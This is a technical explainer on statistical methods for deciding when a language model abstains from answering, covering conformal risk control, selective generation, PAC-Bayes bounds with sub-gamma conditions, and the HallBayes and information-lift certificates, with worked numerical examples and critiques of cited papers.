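Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so the number of wrong answers never rises. Selective risk can still rise, because it divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of answers, which can fall faster. The table gives an invented example with 200 questions.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all 200 | Selective risk |
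|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | 24 | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Medium | 100 | 10 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| High | 70 | 9 | 4.5% | 12.9% |

Raising the threshold from medium to high removes 30 answers, only one of which is wrong. Selective risk rises because the removed answers had a lower error rate than all the answers the system gave at the medium threshold taken together.

The same problem appears in the loss for a single question. Selective risk is at most r when the average of "answered × (wrong − r)" is at most zero, where "answered" and "wrong" are each 1 or 0. If r is 2%, abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer lowers the loss from 0.98 to 0, but abstaining instead of giving a right answer raises it from −0.02 to 0. Every right answer the system gives up therefore violates the theorem's condition, even if selective risk over the whole population falls steadily.

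A developer could still apply the conformal formula, but the theorem would not support the result. At a 2% target, the formula would allow seven errors among 400 accepted answers, compared with three for the exact binomial test of a preset threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a repair that replaces the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that or any more cautious setting. The new loss never rises with caution, so the guarantee holds. For selective risk, though, the repair makes the system abstain on everything, even if the calibration set contains no errors. Each right answer's loss becomes 0 and no longer offsets any errors, while the allowance for the new example is still positive, so the formula can't be satisfied (own derivation).

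They also propose a gentler version, which smooths the average loss instead of each example's loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that this version avoids the worst-case inflation of each example, but its guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of unlimited calibration data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a steadily falling loss makes the algorithm stable when one example is left out, and the second shows that this stability gives risk control. The paper keeps the second step and replaces the first with stability bounds for other kinds of loss. A developer can estimate these bounds from data.

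In practice, selective risk may also stop falling well before it reaches a strict target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested scores based on how uncertain or varied a model's outputs are. These scores could not bring Ministral 8B's selective risk down to 15% at any useful coverage on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. One cause, illustrated with a Qwen model, is that many right and wrong answers have the same semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold can separate them. Adding a small classifier trained to predict correctness reduced the lowest selective risk Ministral could reach.

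### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention, a 2024 method for language models, avoids the problem by controlling a different quantity. Its loss is 1 if the system answers incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Abstaining more can lower this loss but never raise it, so conformal risk control applies directly.

The method therefore controls the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, on average over calibration sets, but not the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions. A 2% limit on that share allows a selective risk of up to 5% at 40% coverage and up to 20% at 10% coverage. With a calibration set of 500 questions, the formula allows nine errors, which would be an error rate of 4.5% if the system answered 200 of them.

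A developer who is sure that coverage will be at least 40% could instead aim to answer at most 0.8% of all questions wrongly, which would keep the average selective risk at 2% or less. The formula then tolerates three errors in 500 examples. If coverage later fell below 40%, the 0.8% target would no longer guarantee the 2% limit.

To compute the confidence score, the language model answers the same question several times and then rates how similar its answers are. Strong agreement counts as high confidence. To measure the error rate, the method compares the returned answer with a reference, using a similarity function with a cutoff to decide whether they match. Conformal prediction can set this cutoff, with a separate guarantee on how accurately the function identifies matches.

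In the reported experiments, the method kept the error rate within the target on several question-answering datasets where the model had no documents to consult. On Temporal Sequences, which has long responses, it abstained significantly less than methods that use log-probability scores. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, they abstained about equally often. A plausible explanation is that a long answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a weak indicator of whether the content is right.

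### Selective generation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, give a PAC-style guarantee on selective risk itself. They call this risk a "false discovery rate", the statistical term for the share of claimed findings that are false. The simpler of their two algorithms directly adapts Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial method, although the paper also uses conformal tools.

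The main change is to the grader. An answer counts as right if the reference answer follows logically from it (entailment). Exact matching would reject "Tom Felton" when the reference says "Thomas Andrew Felton", which would make the system look worse than it is.

Labelling entailment by hand is expensive, so the second algorithm also uses unlabelled examples. An automatic entailment classifier grades them, and the algorithm corrects for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 answers and the classifier marks 150 as wrong. If the classifier has passed 30 wrong answers and failed 20 right ones, the true number of errors is 150 + 30 − 20 = 160. The counts of these mistakes are unknown in practice, so the algorithm uses the human labels to put an upper limit on the wrong answers passed and a lower limit on the right answers failed. It combines these with an upper limit on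 the share of answers marked wrong to get an upper limit on the true error rate.

The experiments used questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 25% and a delta of 2%. The second algorithm used three quarters of the human labels, plus 10,000 unlabelled examples for each model. With it, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73.3% of the questions with a selective risk of 15.9%, and Alpaca-7B, a smaller open model, answered 31.7% with a selective risk of 6.9%. The first algorithm, which used all the human labels, reached 75.4% coverage for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29.6% for Alpaca-7B, so the unlabelled data roughly made up for the missing quarter of the labels.

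Both selective risks are far below 25%, which suggests that the combined limits are loose and that the system abstained more than it had to. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a heuristic version without a guarantee, using agreement among sampled answers as the score, answered 79.1% of the questions at a selective risk of 18.4%, also within the target. When the score was the probability of the answer, the heuristic answered only about 42% (own calculation from the paper's averages). The certified algorithm automatically chooses whether to use either score or both.

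As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem, the guarantee applies to the bound that the algorithm reports, not to the user's target.

### Conformal alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren also control a false discovery rate, but theirs is an average over batches. The system receives m new questions at once and selects some of the answers for release. The method guarantees that the expected share of wrong answers among those selected is at most r, where the share counts as zero if the system selects none.

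The developer splits the labelled data in two, using one part to train a predictor of whether an answer is right and the other as the calibration set. For each new answer, the method counts the wrong calibration answers with a predicted score at least as high, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The result is a p-value, which is small when few wrong calibration answers score as high as the new one.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once, then sets the cutoff. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most r × k/m. Suppose a batch has m = 10 answers, the target is r = 10%, and there are 199 calibration examples. If the smallest six p-values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.030, 0.050 and 0.075, their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The fifth p-value is within its limit but the sixth is not, so the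 system releases five answers, provided the remaining p-values also exceed their limits.

The reasoning behind the limits starts with a fixed cutoff t. Among m answers, the expected number of wrong ones with p-values up to t is at most m × t. If t is r × k/m, this bound equals r × k, or a share r of the k answers released. The full proof must also handle a cutoff that depends on the data.

Batch size affects what the guarantee means. For a batch of one, the share of wrong answers among those released is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. The false discovery rate is then the share of all questions, including those the system abstains on, that it answers wrongly, and the selection rule reduces to the conformal risk control formula for that loss (own derivation). The guarantee comes close to one on average selective risk only when each batch yields many released answers. A chat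 service that has to reply to each question as it arrives can't wait for a large batch.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and the reading-comprehension dataset CoQA, using OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. They also tested it on reports that a model wrote from X-ray scans. Each test batch in the question-answering experiments had 500 questions. By default, they used 70% of the labelled data to build the predictor and 30% for calibration. They counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference reached 0.3 on a standard measure, which is a low bar for factual accuracy.

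*COIN* reports much lower power for conformal alignment than for its own method, but it scored any run that exceeded the target as zero. A method that guarantees its target only on average may exceed it in around half of all runs, so the scoring rule could account for much of the gap.

### SAFER

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) returns a set of answers and uses two risk limits. The first applies to the share of questions for which no sampled answer is right. On the calibration set, the method looks for the smallest number of samples per question that keeps the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on this share within the limit. If even the largest permitted number is not enough, *SAFER* abstains on the whole task at that risk level, rather than on individual questions it judges to be harder.

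The second stage removes doubtful candidates. It uses conformal risk control to set an uncertainty threshold, based only on the calibration questions whose samples include a right answer. A looser filter keeps every right answer that a stricter one would, so the loss never increases as the filter loosens, as conformal risk control requires. With error limits of 10% for sampling and 5% for filtering, the final set should contain a right answer for at least about 85.5% of questions (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855).

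The paper reports that both miss rates stayed within their limits in tests of five language models on three free-form question-answering datasets. The user still has to pick an answer from the set, and neither limit applies to that choice.

The table compares these guarantees with exact binomial calibration.

| Method | Controlled quantity | How the guarantee holds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial calibration | Selective risk | With high probability | One answer or abstention |
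| Split conformal prediction | Share of sets without the right answer | On average | Set |
| Conformal risk control | Expected value of a loss that never rises with caution | On average | Depends on the task |
| Conformal abstention | Share of all questions answered wrongly | On average | One answer or abstention |
| Selective generation | Selective risk, up to the reported bound | With high probability | One answer or abstention |
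| Conformal alignment | Expected share of wrong answers among those released from a batch | On average | One answer or abstention per question |
| SAFER, sampling stage | Share of questions with no right answer among the samples | With high probability | Set, or abstention on the whole task |
| SAFER, filtering stage | Share of questions whose right samples the filter removes, among those that had any | On average | Set |

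## When is a PAC-Bayes bound needed, and what does sub-gamma mean?

Binomial calibration and the conformal methods start from a fixed confidence score and use the labelled examples only to set a cutoff. Suppose a developer also wants to use the labels to build the score, as a weighted sum of the probability the model assigned to the answer, the agreement among repeated samples, and the answer's length. The system answers when the sum exceeds 1, and the developer wants to certify it on the same 500 labelled questions used to choose the weights. Each choice of weights gives a different rule for answering or abstaining, so there are infinitely many candidate rules, and a Bonferroni correction can't divide delta among them.

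A PAC-Bayes bound covers this case. It holds for all candidate rules at once, including whichever one the labels happened to favour, and its margin grows with how far the learned choice departs from a choice made beforehand. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, calls it a continuous version of the union bound, which is the argument behind Bonferroni. (All figures for invented examples below are own arithmetic.)

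*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) traces the method to the late 1990s, to a paper by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and to McAllester, who proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds. Langford and Seeger published a tighter bound in 2001, Maurer improved it in 2004, and Catoni's 2007 monograph introduced many of the techniques still in use. Alquier writes that, as a reviewer, he often had to reject papers because they reproved known results or gave weaker bounds than existing ones.

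### What a learned rule costs

The developer first chooses a probability distribution over the candidate rules, the prior π, without looking at the labels. After seeing the labels, the developer chooses a second distribution, the posterior ρ, which favours rules that did well. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but neither distribution has to express anyone's beliefs, and the bound holds however the developer chooses ρ. The system then draws a rule at random from ρ for each question, and the guarantee applies to the average over these draws.

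The price of learning is the KL divergence from prior to posterior,

KL(ρ‖π) = the average, over rules h drawn from ρ, of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)).

The KL divergence from the prior is zero if the developer ignores the labels and keeps the prior. If the prior gives equal weight to M rules and the developer chooses one, the divergence is ln M, so 5 nats corresponds to choosing one rule out of about 148.

For the three weights, the prior could be a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 1 for each weight. If the posterior narrows each weight to a standard deviation of 0.2, the KL divergence between posterior and prior is 3.4 nats. Moving the centre of the posterior a distance of 1.8 from zero adds another 1.6, for a total of 5 nats. For a network with 1,000 weights, each narrowed by the same factor, the divergence would be more than 1,100 nats even with the centre at zero, which is too large for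 a useful bound from 500 examples.

The example also shows why the method needs randomness. Under a continuous prior, any single setting of the weights has probability zero, so a posterior that puts all its probability on one setting has an infinite KL divergence from the prior. A developer who would rather draw one rule and keep it can use a variant in Alquier's tutorial, which replaces the KL divergence with ln(ρ(h)/π(h)), where h is the rule drawn. The failure probability then covers the draw of both the rule and the data.

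### The derivation

As in conformal abstention, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Let J(h) be the true average loss of rule h, which is the share of all questions it answers wrongly, and let Ĵ(h) be the same share in the calibration set. The aim is to bound J(h) from above.

Take one rule, fixed in advance, and a number λ > 0. Because the n examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives

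E exp(nλ(J(h) − Ĵ(h))) ≤ exp(nλ²/8),

where E is the average over possible calibration sets. Exponentials of this kind are called exponential moments. They give large gaps between J and Ĵ a very heavy weight, so a limit on their average makes large gaps rare.

We next average both sides over rules drawn from the prior. Because the prior doesn't depend on the data, we can swap this average with the expectation over the data. The prior average of exp(f(h)) therefore has an expected value of at most 1, where f(h) = nλ(J(h) − Ĵ(h)) − nλ²/8. If a developer adjusted the prior after seeing the calibration labels, the swap would not be justified and the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

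The next step, change of measure, replaces the prior with the posterior. For any function f and any ρ,

average of f under ρ ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(average of exp(f) under π).

This inequality holds for every ρ simultaneously, including one learned from the calibration set. This lets us extend a statement about a prior chosen without seeing the labels to a rule chosen using them.

Markov's inequality finishes the proof. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/delta with probability at most delta. With probability at least 1 − delta, then, the logarithm on the right is at most ln(1/delta). Substituting f, dividing by nλ and writing A for (KL + ln(1/delta))/n gives

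J(ρ) ≤ Ĵ(ρ) + A/λ + λ/8,

where J(ρ) and Ĵ(ρ) are averages over rules drawn from ρ. (Alquier's λ is n times the one used here.)

The last term comes from Hoeffding's lemma and, like the Hoeffding bound for a preset threshold, is larger than necessary for error rates near 2%. If the gap between the mean and a single loss instead satisfies a condition called sub-gamma, with variance factor v and scale c, then λ/8 becomes λv/(2(1 − cλ)). The sum of the last two terms is smallest when λ = 1/(c + √(v/(2A))), and the margin is then

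√(2vA) + cA.

The first term shrinks as 1/√n and usually dominates. The second shrinks as 1/n and allows for occasional large deviations.

### Fixing lambda in advance

The proof handles one value of λ. For each value, the bound can fail on some calibration sets, with total probability up to delta, and those sets can differ from one value to another. A developer who tries many values on the data and reports the smallest bound makes the same mistake as trying many thresholds at full delta. The best λ can't be chosen in advance, because it depends on A, and A depends on the KL divergence, which the developer learns only after fitting the posterior.

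One valid solution is for the developer to fix a maximum KL divergence beforehand, say 5 nats, set λ for that value, and accept only posteriors within the limit. The margin √(2vA) + cA, computed with KL = 5, then holds for all of them, provided that v and c are known.

The alternative is a grid of K values of λ with delta/K for each, which replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(K/delta). Alquier's simplest grid lets nλ be any whole number from 1 to n. With 500 examples, this adds 6.2 nats, more than the whole learning budget. Using powers of e between 1 and n gives only seven values and adds just under 2 nats, but the nearest value on the grid may then be some distance from the best one.

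For a single rule fixed in advance, the KL term disappears and the developer can calculate the best λ from n, delta, v and c. This gives the margin in Bernstein's inequality, with nothing added for optimising λ. For learned rules, optimising λ does add to the margin. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) states the optimised margin for every posterior at once, but its proof relies on an unspecified "peeling" step and adds nothing to the bound to account for it.

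### The sub-gamma condition

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, take the definition from the textbook on concentration inequalities by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart. A variable X with mean zero is sub-gamma, with variance factor v and scale c, if

ln E exp(λX) ≤ λ²v/(2(1 − cλ)) for every λ between 0 and 1/c.

The name comes from the gamma distribution, which satisfies the condition once its mean has been subtracted. Under this condition, X exceeds √(2vs) + cs with probability at most e^(−s). This bound falls off like a normal distribution's tail when s is small and the first term dominates, and like an exponential distribution's tail when s is large and the second term dominates.

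| Upper tail | Limit on ln E exp(λX) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | λ²v/2 for every λ > 0 | Any bounded variable |
| Sub-exponential | λ²v/2 for λ up to some limit | Exponential waiting time |
| Sub-gamma | λ²v/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ below 1/c | Gamma variable |
| Power law | None: the moment is infinite for every λ > 0 | Pareto variable |

Sub-Gaussian variables are the special case c = 0 of the sub-gamma condition. The sub-exponential and sub-gamma conditions describe the same variables with different constants. A sub-exponential variable is sub-gamma because dividing by 1 − cλ only loosens the upper limit. Conversely, a sub-gamma variable satisfies ln E exp(λX) ≤ λ²v for λ up to 1/(2c), which is the sub-exponential condition with a doubled variance factor. The sub-gamma form is useful because it separates the variance from the scale, so a rare error with a small variance gets a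 small first term.

Power-law tails are too heavy to satisfy the sub-gamma condition. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds 50 with a probability of about 2 in 10²², but if a tail falls off as 1/x², the probability is 1 in 2,500. For any λ > 0, exp(λx) eventually grows faster than any power of x, so the exponential moment is infinite and no choice of v and c can bound it. Akter and colleagues mistakenly present sub-gamma bounds as a way to handle power-law tails that sub-exponential bounds cannot. Their own statistic meets the condition only because they clip it to a finite range.

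A variable that never exceeds b is sub-gamma, with c = b/3 and v equal to its variance. The factor of 1/3 comes from the inequality e^x − 1 − x ≤ x²/(2(1 − x/3)) for x between 0 and 3. This follows from the series for e^x, because k! is at least 2·3^(k−2) for every k ≥ 2. In the abstention problem, X is J minus the loss. X can't exceed 1, so c = 1/3 is valid.

It is also more cautious than necessary, because only the upper tail of X matters here, and X is large when the loss is small. Van Erven proves that a nonnegative loss needs no scale term (c = 0) if v is the mean of the squared loss instead of the variance.

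### What five nats cost with 500 examples

Take n = 500, delta = 5%, a learning cost of 5 nats, c = 1/3 and v = 0.01. Then

A = (5 + ln 20)/500 = 0.0160,

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.0160) + 0.0160/3 = 0.0179 + 0.0053 = 0.0232.

The margin is about 2.3 percentage points, which alone exceeds a 2% target. A developer who measured a rate of 1% could claim a bound of 3.3%. If the developer had used a grid of ten values for λ instead of a fixed budget, the margin would be at least 2.7 points.

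Even this calculation is too favorable to the method, because the developer doesn't know v. For a loss of 0 or 1, the variance is J(1 − J), so a variance of at most 0.01 means that J is at most about 1% (or above 99%). A developer who could justify assuming v = 0.01 would therefore already know what the bound is meant to establish. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) offers sub-gamma bounds that don't require both parameters, the first such bounds as far as its authors know, but simpler methods are available for errors counted as 0 or 1.

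Van Erven's version is one of them. With c = 0, the mean squared loss equals J itself. Moving J to one side gives J ≤ (Ĵ + A/λ)/(1 − λ/2), which contains no unknown quantity. The other is the binary-KL bound of Langford, Seeger and Maurer, which Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, count among the tightest known. It doesn't limit the difference between J and Ĵ directly. It limits how surprising the measured rate would be if J were the true one:

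Ĵ·ln(Ĵ/J) + (1 − Ĵ)·ln((1 − Ĵ)/(1 − J)) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/delta))/n.

The bound on J is the largest value that satisfies this. It does not require choosing λ, but it includes an extra term, ln(2√n), which is 3.8 nats for 500 examples. The table compares the bounds for a measured rate of 1% and a learning cost of 5 nats.

| Bound | Guaranteed share of all questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| McAllester's square-root form, as Alquier gives it | 18.8% |
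| Hoeffding form, λ set in advance for 5 nats | 9.9% |
| Van Erven's variance form, λ = 0.8 set in advance | 5.0% |
| Binary-KL form | 4.9% |
| Catoni's form, parameter set in advance at 1.4 | 3.9% |
| Sub-gamma form, v = 0.01 assumed | 3.3% |

Catoni's bound has a parameter that plays the role of λ, and 1.4 is the best value for this measured rate. A developer could claim 3.9% only by choosing that value before seeing the calibration data. Foong and colleagues call searching for it on that data "illegal" unless a union bound accounts for the search. They also prove that, for given data, no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes argument can be tighter than Catoni's with the best parameter, so 3.9% is the lowest bound that argument can give here without outside knowledge, such as a value for v.

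Fixing λ without regard to the sample size has a different drawback. Germain and colleagues set λ to 1 in their sub-gamma bound, which makes the margin A + v/(2(1 − c)). With the example's numbers, that is 2.35 points, only slightly more than the best λ gives. But the second term is 0.75 points for any n. With 50,000 examples, the margin would still be about 0.77 points, while a λ suited to that sample size would bring it below 0.2.

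### From the share of wrong answers to selective risk

The bounds so far limit J, which a system can keep low by answering few questions. A fixed penalty for each abstention, as in Chow's rule, discourages this but doesn't bound the error rate among the answers given.

Selective risk is J divided by coverage, so the developer also needs a lower bound on coverage. Coverage is one minus the average of a second loss, equal to 1 when the system abstains, and the same PAC-Bayes argument applies to it. Giving each bound delta/2 makes the chance that either fails at most delta. When both hold,

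selective risk ≤ (upper bound on J)/(lower bound on coverage).

Suppose the learned rule answers 400 of the 500 calibration questions and gets five wrong, for a measured selective risk of 1.25%. Under a posterior, these counts are averages over the rules drawn. With a KL term of 5 nats and delta/2 = 2.5%, the binary-KL form gives J of at most 5.0% and coverage of at least 70.2%. Dividing the two bounds gives a selective risk of at most 7.2%. For a threshold fixed in advance, the exact binomial bound from five errors in 400 answers is 2.6%.

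Measuring coverage takes no labels. With 10,000 fresh unlabelled questions, the developer could show that coverage is above 79.2%, which would lower the bound on selective risk slightly, to 6.4%.

Getting all 400 answers right wouldn't be enough to guarantee the 2% target either. The binary-KL bounds would then give a selective risk of at most 3.5% from the labelled set alone, and even the floor that Foong and colleagues derived would give 2.4%. To reach 2% with the binary-KL form, 5 nats and 80% coverage, the developer would need about 875 labelled questions, with no errors among the 700 or so answered. With a preset threshold, 149 error-free answers would be enough.

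### When PAC-Bayes is worth its price

A PAC-Bayes bound is rarely needed for a finite list of candidates. The 5 nats that account for choosing one of 148 rules would also cover a Bonferroni correction with exact binomial bounds. With that correction, 396 accepted answers without an error are enough to certify an error rate of at most 2%, so the developer with 400 right answers would pass. The exact calculation works directly on the accepted answers, so it loses nothing to a separate bound on coverage, and it avoids the slack in the exponential-moment argument.

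For an infinite family, the usual alternative to a PAC-Bayes bound is a held-out set. If the developer splits the 500 questions as before, learning the weights on 200 and certifying on 300, the system can make one error among 240 accepted answers and still pass. A system with a true selective risk of 0.5% would pass this test about 66% of the time, but it could never pass with the 5-nat bounds above. Learning the weights from 200 examples instead of 500 will make them somewhat worse, but probably not by much, because there are only three weights.

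PAC-Bayes looks most attractive when labels are so scarce that holding some out for testing would hurt learning. Foong and colleagues tested it in that setting, on simple one-dimensional classification problems with roughly 30 to 60 examples. They tuned both the prior and the form of the bound to the type of problem, which favored PAC-Bayes. It was competitive with a held-out set certified by the Chernoff bound, a common approximation to the binomial calculation, but the exact binomial bound on held-out data gave better guarantees. This is evidence against PAC-Bayes in the setting where it should do best, but it is not conclusive, because the problems were artificial and a score for language-model answers may be harder to learn from a few dozen labels.

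The best-known successes of PAC-Bayes came from reducing the KL term. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first error bounds below 100% for deep networks, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Alquier reports that their bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the actual error rate was about 3%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reached a bound of 2.79% with a test error of 2%. They built the prior from one part of the data and calculated the bound on the rest, so the posterior stayed close to the prior. This is sample splitting again, except that the second part of the data can be used to improve the rule as well as to certify it.

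A developer of an abstaining system could do the same with labels from an earlier version of the product. If the prior is centred on the old weights and the new labels move them only slightly, the KL divergence from the prior might be a fraction of a nat. Even at zero nats, with 400 error-free answers among 500 questions, the binary-KL bounds give a selective risk of at most about 2.0%, so a 2% target leaves almost no room for learning or mistakes. The earlier example, with five errors and 5 nats, would comfortably meet a 10% target. The method suits loose targets, large labelled sets and small adjustments to a rule that already works. It also suits a developer who wants to compare many learned rules on the same labels and keep a valid bound for each.

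When a large network computes the score, a useful PAC-Bayes bound on the network itself is usually unavailable. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, describe generalization bounds for deep models as typically vacuous (allowing an error rate of 100% or more), impossible to compute, or restricted to particular kinds of model. They instead certify a simpler surrogate model, using PAC-Bayes or one of two other methods, and then use unlabelled data to bound how far its risk can differ from the original's. This approach could suit abstention, since an operator of a question-answering service has plenty of unlabelled questions, but any disagreement between the two models adds to the bound, and a 2% target allows little disagreement.

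## How does the information-lift certificate decide whether to answer?

The information-lift certificate is a method for abstention built on a sub-gamma PAC-Bayes bound. Akter and colleagues propose it because, in their view, confidence scores based on entropy or on agreement among sampled answers lack formal guarantees. HallBayes, an open-source tool of 2025 that estimates the risk of a hallucination, uses a similar idea. Both methods compare what a model does with what it would do if it knew less. (All figures for invented examples below are own arithmetic.)

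### HallBayes

HallBayes gives a model the user's question and several weakened versions of it, called skeleton prompts. If the prompt contains evidence, the tool erases it to make the skeletons. Otherwise, it masks names, numbers and titles, so a question about the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics might lose both the year and the prize. If the model answers the full question but refuses the skeletons, its decision to answer depended on the missing details. If it answers the skeletons just as readily, it may be guessing from the form of the question.

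The information budget measures this difference in nats. The tool compares it with a required budget, which depends on the target risk r and on q, the lowest probability of success among the weakened versions:

required budget = (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/q) + r·ln(r/(1 − q)).

The required budget is the KL divergence between a coin that succeeds with probability 1 − r and one that succeeds with probability q. The system answers if the available budget is at least as large as the required budget. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2025) gives an example in which the target r is 5% and the available budget is 2.0 nats. If q is 0.10, the required budget is 1.994 nats and the system answers. If q is 0.02, the required budget is 3.519 nats and the system abstains.

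A tutorial, deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator*, runs the tool with GPT-4o on questions about the physics prize.

| Question | Evidence in the prompt | Budget | Required | Risk bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 winners | None | 8.21 | 1.89 | 0.0% | Answer |
| 2019 winners | 2019 press release | 12.00 | 1.89 | 54.1% | Answer |
| 2022 winners | 2019 press release and a note on Tesla | 0.00 | 1.89 | 100.0% | Refuse |

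All three decisions are sensible, but in the second row the tool answers even though its risk bound is 54.1%. The decision and the bound seem to use different values of q. For a 5% target, a required budget of 1.89 nats corresponds to a q of one in nine, while a risk bound of 54.1% corresponds to about one in a trillion (own arithmetic).

The tutorial names *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) as the research behind the tool. In a later version of the theory, Chlon and colleagues replace skeleton prompts with reorderings of the same evidence. They also require a reference that determines whether the outcome is right, such as a database lookup, a unit test or a calibrated verifier. Their claims don't cover free-form generation without a verifier.

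The budget depends directly on the reference. When the outcome is right according to the reference, the budget is the average of −ln q over the reorderings, where q is the model's probability for the right outcome. If q is 10% in every ordering, the budget of 2.30 nats exceeds the requirement of 1.99, so the model answers (own arithmetic). But q here comes from the full prompt, so a low value means that the model is probably wrong, whereas a low q from a skeleton prompt could reasonably be read as a sign of useful evidence.

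The paper's held-out test used 528 questions and a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The system abstained on 24.1% of the questions. The reported hallucination rate was 0.0% to 0.7%, but only 80.5% of the attempted answers were correct. The paper uses separate criteria for hallucination and task accuracy. The budgets in this test used the known right answers, which a deployed question-answering system wouldn't have.

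### Lift, clipping and the two averages

Akter and colleagues make their comparison token by token, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. The information lift of a token is

L = ln P − ln S,

where P is its probability under the full model and S its probability under the skeleton. In HallBayes, the skeleton is a weakened prompt. Here it is a baseline distribution over the vocabulary, although one appendix still describes it as "induced by a skeleton prompt/projection".

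If the model assigns the gene name "BRCA1" a probability of 0.10 and the skeleton assigns it 0.01, the lift of "BRCA1" is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A word like "the" has a lift near zero because its two probabilities are nearly equal.

The method then clips each lift to between 0 and B, which is 12 by default. A rare typo with a lift of −5.2 therefore counts as 0. The upper limit matters only if the model assigns a token more than about 163,000 times the probability that the skeleton does. Clipping stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the total and gives the statistic the finite range that the theory requires. The paper does not apply clipping consistently, since it reports an average budget of −1.2 for incoherent dialogue, and clipped lifts can't add up to a negative number.

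The paper uses the symbol Δ̂ for two averages. One, here called the calibration mean, is the mean over the n calibration examples. The other, here called the answer budget, is the mean over the tokens of a single answer and acts as that answer's confidence score. Elsewhere, the paper defines the budget as the sum over an answer's tokens instead of the mean.

### The BRCA1 example

The paper illustrates the decision with a biomedical question, "What is the role of BRCA1 in DNA repair?" The target risk is 5% and the threshold is 4.5. The model's correct answer begins "BRCA1 is crucial for repairing double-strand breaks". The informative tokens have lifts above 1.5, and the generic ones have little or none. The final budget of 5.2 is above the threshold, so the system returns the answer.

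The probabilities in the next table are invented to match that total, treating each word as one token.

| Token | Model | Skeleton | Lift | Clipped lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0 |
| crucial | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| for | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| repairing | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| double-strand | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
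| breaks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 5.2, which passes the threshold, but the mean is 0.74, which doesn't. In the example, the budget "accumulates over the sequence", so the score appears to be the sum. The choice matters because clipped lifts are never negative, so extra words can't lower a sum, while generic words lower a mean.

The paper contrasts this with a wrong answer, "BRCA1 causes cancer by activating oncogenes", whose budget reaches only 2.8, so the system abstains. According to the paper, the key tokens may have high probability under the model but are "poorly explained by a general biological skeleton", which gives them low or negative lifts. By the paper's definition, such tokens should have high lifts. If the model gives "oncogenes" a probability of 0.30 and the skeleton gives it 0.001, the lift is 5.7 nats, enough to pass the threshold on its own. The paper gives the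 same reversed explanation for why dangerous medical claims often have low lift. The definition can produce a low budget for the wrong answer, but only if the skeleton assigns its wording nearly as high a probability as the model does.

### Choosing a skeleton

The paper recommends a skeleton based on how varied the task's vocabulary is, measured by the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). For ratios above 0.7, it recommends a smoothed copy of the model. For ratios below 0.3, as in a narrow legal or medical field, it recommends an n-gram model, which predicts words from counts of short word sequences in the field's texts. If the domain is unfamiliar, the developer can optimise a skeleton instead.

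The developer smooths the model by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. The default temperature T is 1.5, or 2.0 for computer code. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Smoothing changes these to 0.81 and 0.19, so the more likely token has a lift of 0.10 nats and the other has a clipped lift of zero. A token with probability 1 always has a lift of zero, because smoothing leaves it unchanged. Under an n-gram skeleton, the same token could have a large lift if it is rare in the field's texts. The same answer can therefore have very different budgets under the two skeletons, and a threshold calibrated with one isn't valid for the other.

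The third option, variational skeleton design, looks for the distribution S that minimises

KL(P‖S) − λ × (average clipped lift under P).

The first term pulls the skeleton towards the model, which would bring every lift to zero. The second rewards lift, and λ sets the balance between them. Akter and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.3 and 0.7. The algorithm starts from the smoothed model, takes small steps that lower the objective, and keeps every probability at least 10⁻⁸. They report that it converges in about 25 to 50 steps.

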